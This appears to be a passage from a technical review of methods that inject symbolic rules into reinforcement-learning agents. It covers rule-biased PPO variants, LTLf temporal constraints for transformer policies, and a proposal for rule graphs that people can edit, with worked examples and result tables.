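The first method, H-PPO-Product, changes how the agent picks actions during training. It multiplies the probability of each recommended action by 1 + λε, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Here λ is the trust in the rules, at most 1, and ε falls to zero during training. The factor never exceeds 2, so the method adds at most ln 2, about 0.69, to an action's score and never rules out an action. If one of five equally likely actions is recommended, the largest factor raises its probability from 20% to 33%. The effect compounds over a sequence, so the chance of taking two recommended actions in a row rises from 4% to 11%.

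The second method, H-PPO-SymLoss, leaves the choice of actions alone and adds a term to the training objective. PPO normally compares an action's new probability with its old one. It multiplies the ratio by the advantage A, which is how much better than average the action turned out, and stops pushing once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction of the push. The extra term has the same form but replaces the old probability with a reference:

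min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A), with ρ = π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)

The clip function limits ρ to that range. To build π_ref, the program gives each recommended action a weight η and every other action 1 − η, then rescales these weights to sum to 1. Θ sets the weight of the new term relative to the ordinary PPO objective. With five actions, one recommendation and η = 0.8, the reference probability is 50% for the recommended action and 12.5% for each of the others. The term then has the following direct effects.

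| Result of the action | Recommended action | Any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | Raised until it reaches 60% | Not raised beyond 15% |
| Worse than average | Not lowered below 40% | Lowered until it reaches 10% |

At the start, when every action has a probability of 20%, the term reinforces a recommended action that went well but does not discourage one that went badly. It discourages other actions that went badly but does not reinforce those that went well. The ordinary PPO term still responds to every result. If the agent has never found a reward, all advantages are close to zero, so the rule has almost no effect. H-PPO-Product, by contrast, steers the agent from the first step.

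### What happened with incomplete rules

The tests used three kinds of task, and the agent received a reward only on completing a task. In DoorKey, the agent finds the right key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. In OfficeWorld, it fetches things or visits rooms in order, and in WaterWorld, it touches moving balls in a given order of colours. Murari and colleagues tuned PPO on the easiest versions and kept most settings for the harder ones. Many of the rules covered only part of the harder tasks.

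| Task | Missing from the rules | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16×16 grid, four keys | How to move around the grid | Product |
| Patrol rooms A, B and C | How to move around the grid | SymLoss |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Everything about the mail | SymLoss |
| WaterWorld, two colour sequences | The second sequence | Product |
| WaterWorld, three colour sequences | The second and third | Product |

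*"Best" means the highest return at the end of training.*

In the largest DoorKey task, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible return. With two colour sequences in WaterWorld, it reached a return of nearly 0.6, while H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than PPO without rules. In the coffee-and-mail task, H-PPO-Product learned fastest but levelled off slightly above 0.65, and H-PPO-SymLoss overtook it. This pattern fits how the two methods update the policy, since H-PPO-Product's biased choices help the agent find its first successes, while the extra loss term in H-PPO-SymLoss helps it consolidate them.

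An incomplete rule can mislead an agent just as a wrong one can. For example, the coffee rules recommend going to the office as soon as the agent has coffee, even if it still has to fetch the mail. This may have limited H-PPO-Product's performance, though its guidance had faded by the end of training. Murari and colleagues did not test deliberately false rules.

They also compared their methods with a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives extra reward for each stage. Their version added a small bonus for following the rules or a small penalty for ignoring them. In the 8×8 DoorKey grid with four keys, the agent trained this way earned no reward throughout training. So rules that work as guidance can fail when used as rewards, although other bonus sizes might have done better.

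Both rule weights start high and fall to zero. Murari and colleagues set this schedule by hand and checked it against alternatives. A constant, high Θ often held back exploration and led to worse final policies. Keeping some of the bias in H-PPO-Product helped in the hardest tasks and slightly hurt in the easiest one. Murari and colleagues do not report the values of λ and η or measure how often the finished policies follow the rules. Once both weights reach zero, nothing makes the policies follow them.

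*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026), a forerunner with two of the same authors, directly tested how much an agent should trust the rules. It gave recommended actions a weight of ρ and the others 1 − ρ, with ρ set to 0.8 by experiment. Values of 0.5 or less and values close to 1 gave worse results. At 0.5 the rules have no influence, and below that the agent avoids the actions they recommend. Near 1, the agent relies too heavily on rules that came from simpler tasks.

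Their method also multiplies each Q-value by 1 + ε times the action's weight. This works for the positive returns in their tasks but fails in the example city. With ε = 1 and a rule favouring testing, the Q-value of testing falls from −5 to −9, while that of lockdown falls only from −4 to −4.8. The rule makes testing look worse, as in the soft method of 2021.

### Temporal rules for transformer policies

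All the rules so far concern single steps. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train policies on rules about whole episodes. LTLf is linear temporal logic for finite sequences. In it, G means "always" and F means "eventually". The rule

G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal)

requires the agent never to step on a bomb and to reach a goal before the episode ends. A standard tool turns it into an automaton, a small machine that reads the episode one step at a time.

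| Current state | Bomb | Goal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Failed | Reached | Searching |
| Reached | Failed | Reached | Reached |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The episode satisfies the rule if the automaton finishes in "Reached". The policies are transformers, the kind of network used in language models, trained on a fixed set of recorded episodes. Because a transformer predicts probabilities, training uses a soft automaton that keeps a probability for each of its states. Suppose every step has a 10% chance of a bomb and a 20% chance of a goal, and either one ends the episode.

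| | Searching | Reached | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After one step | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After two steps | 49% | 34% | 17% |

If the episode stops there, the rule holds with probability 0.34. The logic loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, here 1.08. Moving the 10% from bombs to goals would raise the probability to 0.51 and lower the loss to 0.67. Every operation is an addition or multiplication, so the program can calculate how each predicted probability affects the loss. In practice it samples several episodes, using a form of random sampling that stays differentiable, and averages the results. It then minimises

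α · logic loss + (1 − α) · imitation loss

where the imitation loss measures how badly the transformer predicts the recorded data.

Some transformers predict future states as well as actions. Decision Transformers predict only actions, so the program needs a second network to predict the resulting states. If those predictions are wrong, the automaton evaluates episodes that would not happen.

The tests used a small grid with bombs, walls and goals. The table shows the published results for training without the rule (α = 0) and with the best α.

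| Model and rule | α | Rule satisfied | Goal reached | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, no bombs | 0 | 0% | 0% | −1.35 |
| | 0.4 | 100% | 50% | −1.44 |
| Decision Transformer, no bombs and reach a goal | 0 | 0% | 0% | −1.35 |
| | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0.87 |
| Trajectory Transformer, no bombs | 0 | 35.3% | 1.8% | −0.93 |
| | 0.8 | 49.9% | 2.7% | −0.79 |
| Trajectory Transformer, no bombs and reach a goal | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | −0.93 |
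| | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | −0.90 |

*A Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards.*

The first pair of rows shows why a safety rule alone may not be enough. An agent that wanders until time runs out satisfies "no bombs". Adding "reach a goal" to the rule solved this for the Decision Transformer, but the Trajectory Transformer still hit a bomb in 65% of episodes.

The perfect scores come from either two or three training runs, as Ansarifard and colleagues give both numbers. They tried a range of α values and picked the one with the highest satisfaction, then the highest return, so the best rows somewhat overstate performance. The choice of α was also unstable. In their June preprint, the best α for the Decision Transformer was 0.8 for both rules, and values up to 0.4 did not help. The return with the rule about goals was −0.78 in that preprint and 0.87 in the version published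 in July.

Here too, compliance is measured but not guaranteed. The automaton is used only in training, and the trained transformer picks the most likely next step. Ansarifard and colleagues mention that the automaton could also restrict those choices at run time, but they leave this to later work.

### A proposal for rules that people can edit

When a rule changes, each of these methods needs more training. Khandelwal and colleagues propose to avoid much of this retraining by storing the rules in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the relations between them. The graph has three parts. Applicability rules describe when an action makes sense, for example that only items marked dishwasher-safe belong in the dishwasher. Hard constraints forbid actions, and soft preferences assign them penalties.

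A mask enforces the hard constraints, including new prohibitions as soon as they are added. It needs correct facts and at least one permitted action, and it does not ensure good behaviour. Suppose the example city's policy has learned to choose lockdowns 99% of the time, doing nothing 0.8% and testing 0.2%. If lockdowns are then banned, the masked policy does nothing 80% of the time and tests 20% of the time, although testing is much better. Khandelwal and colleagues expect such cases and suggest a limited amount of further training.

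Applicability rules only guide the policy. For preferences, the proposal replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost of an action, but it does not specify how to choose λ. The λc term is an ordinary penalty and can change which policy is best. Because a trained policy network does not use the reward when it acts, editing c has no effect until training resumes. The proposal's other option, reweighting the permitted actions directly, would take effect immediately.

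Khandelwal and colleagues have not yet tested the idea. They propose to measure how often an agent succeeds and how often it breaks a rule right after an edit, and how quickly its performance recovers within a fixed training budget. They consider the link between the graph's symbols and the agent's observations a central risk. If the graph forbids a tool "in maintenance mode" and the agent cannot detect that mode, a correct edit to the graph may have no effect.
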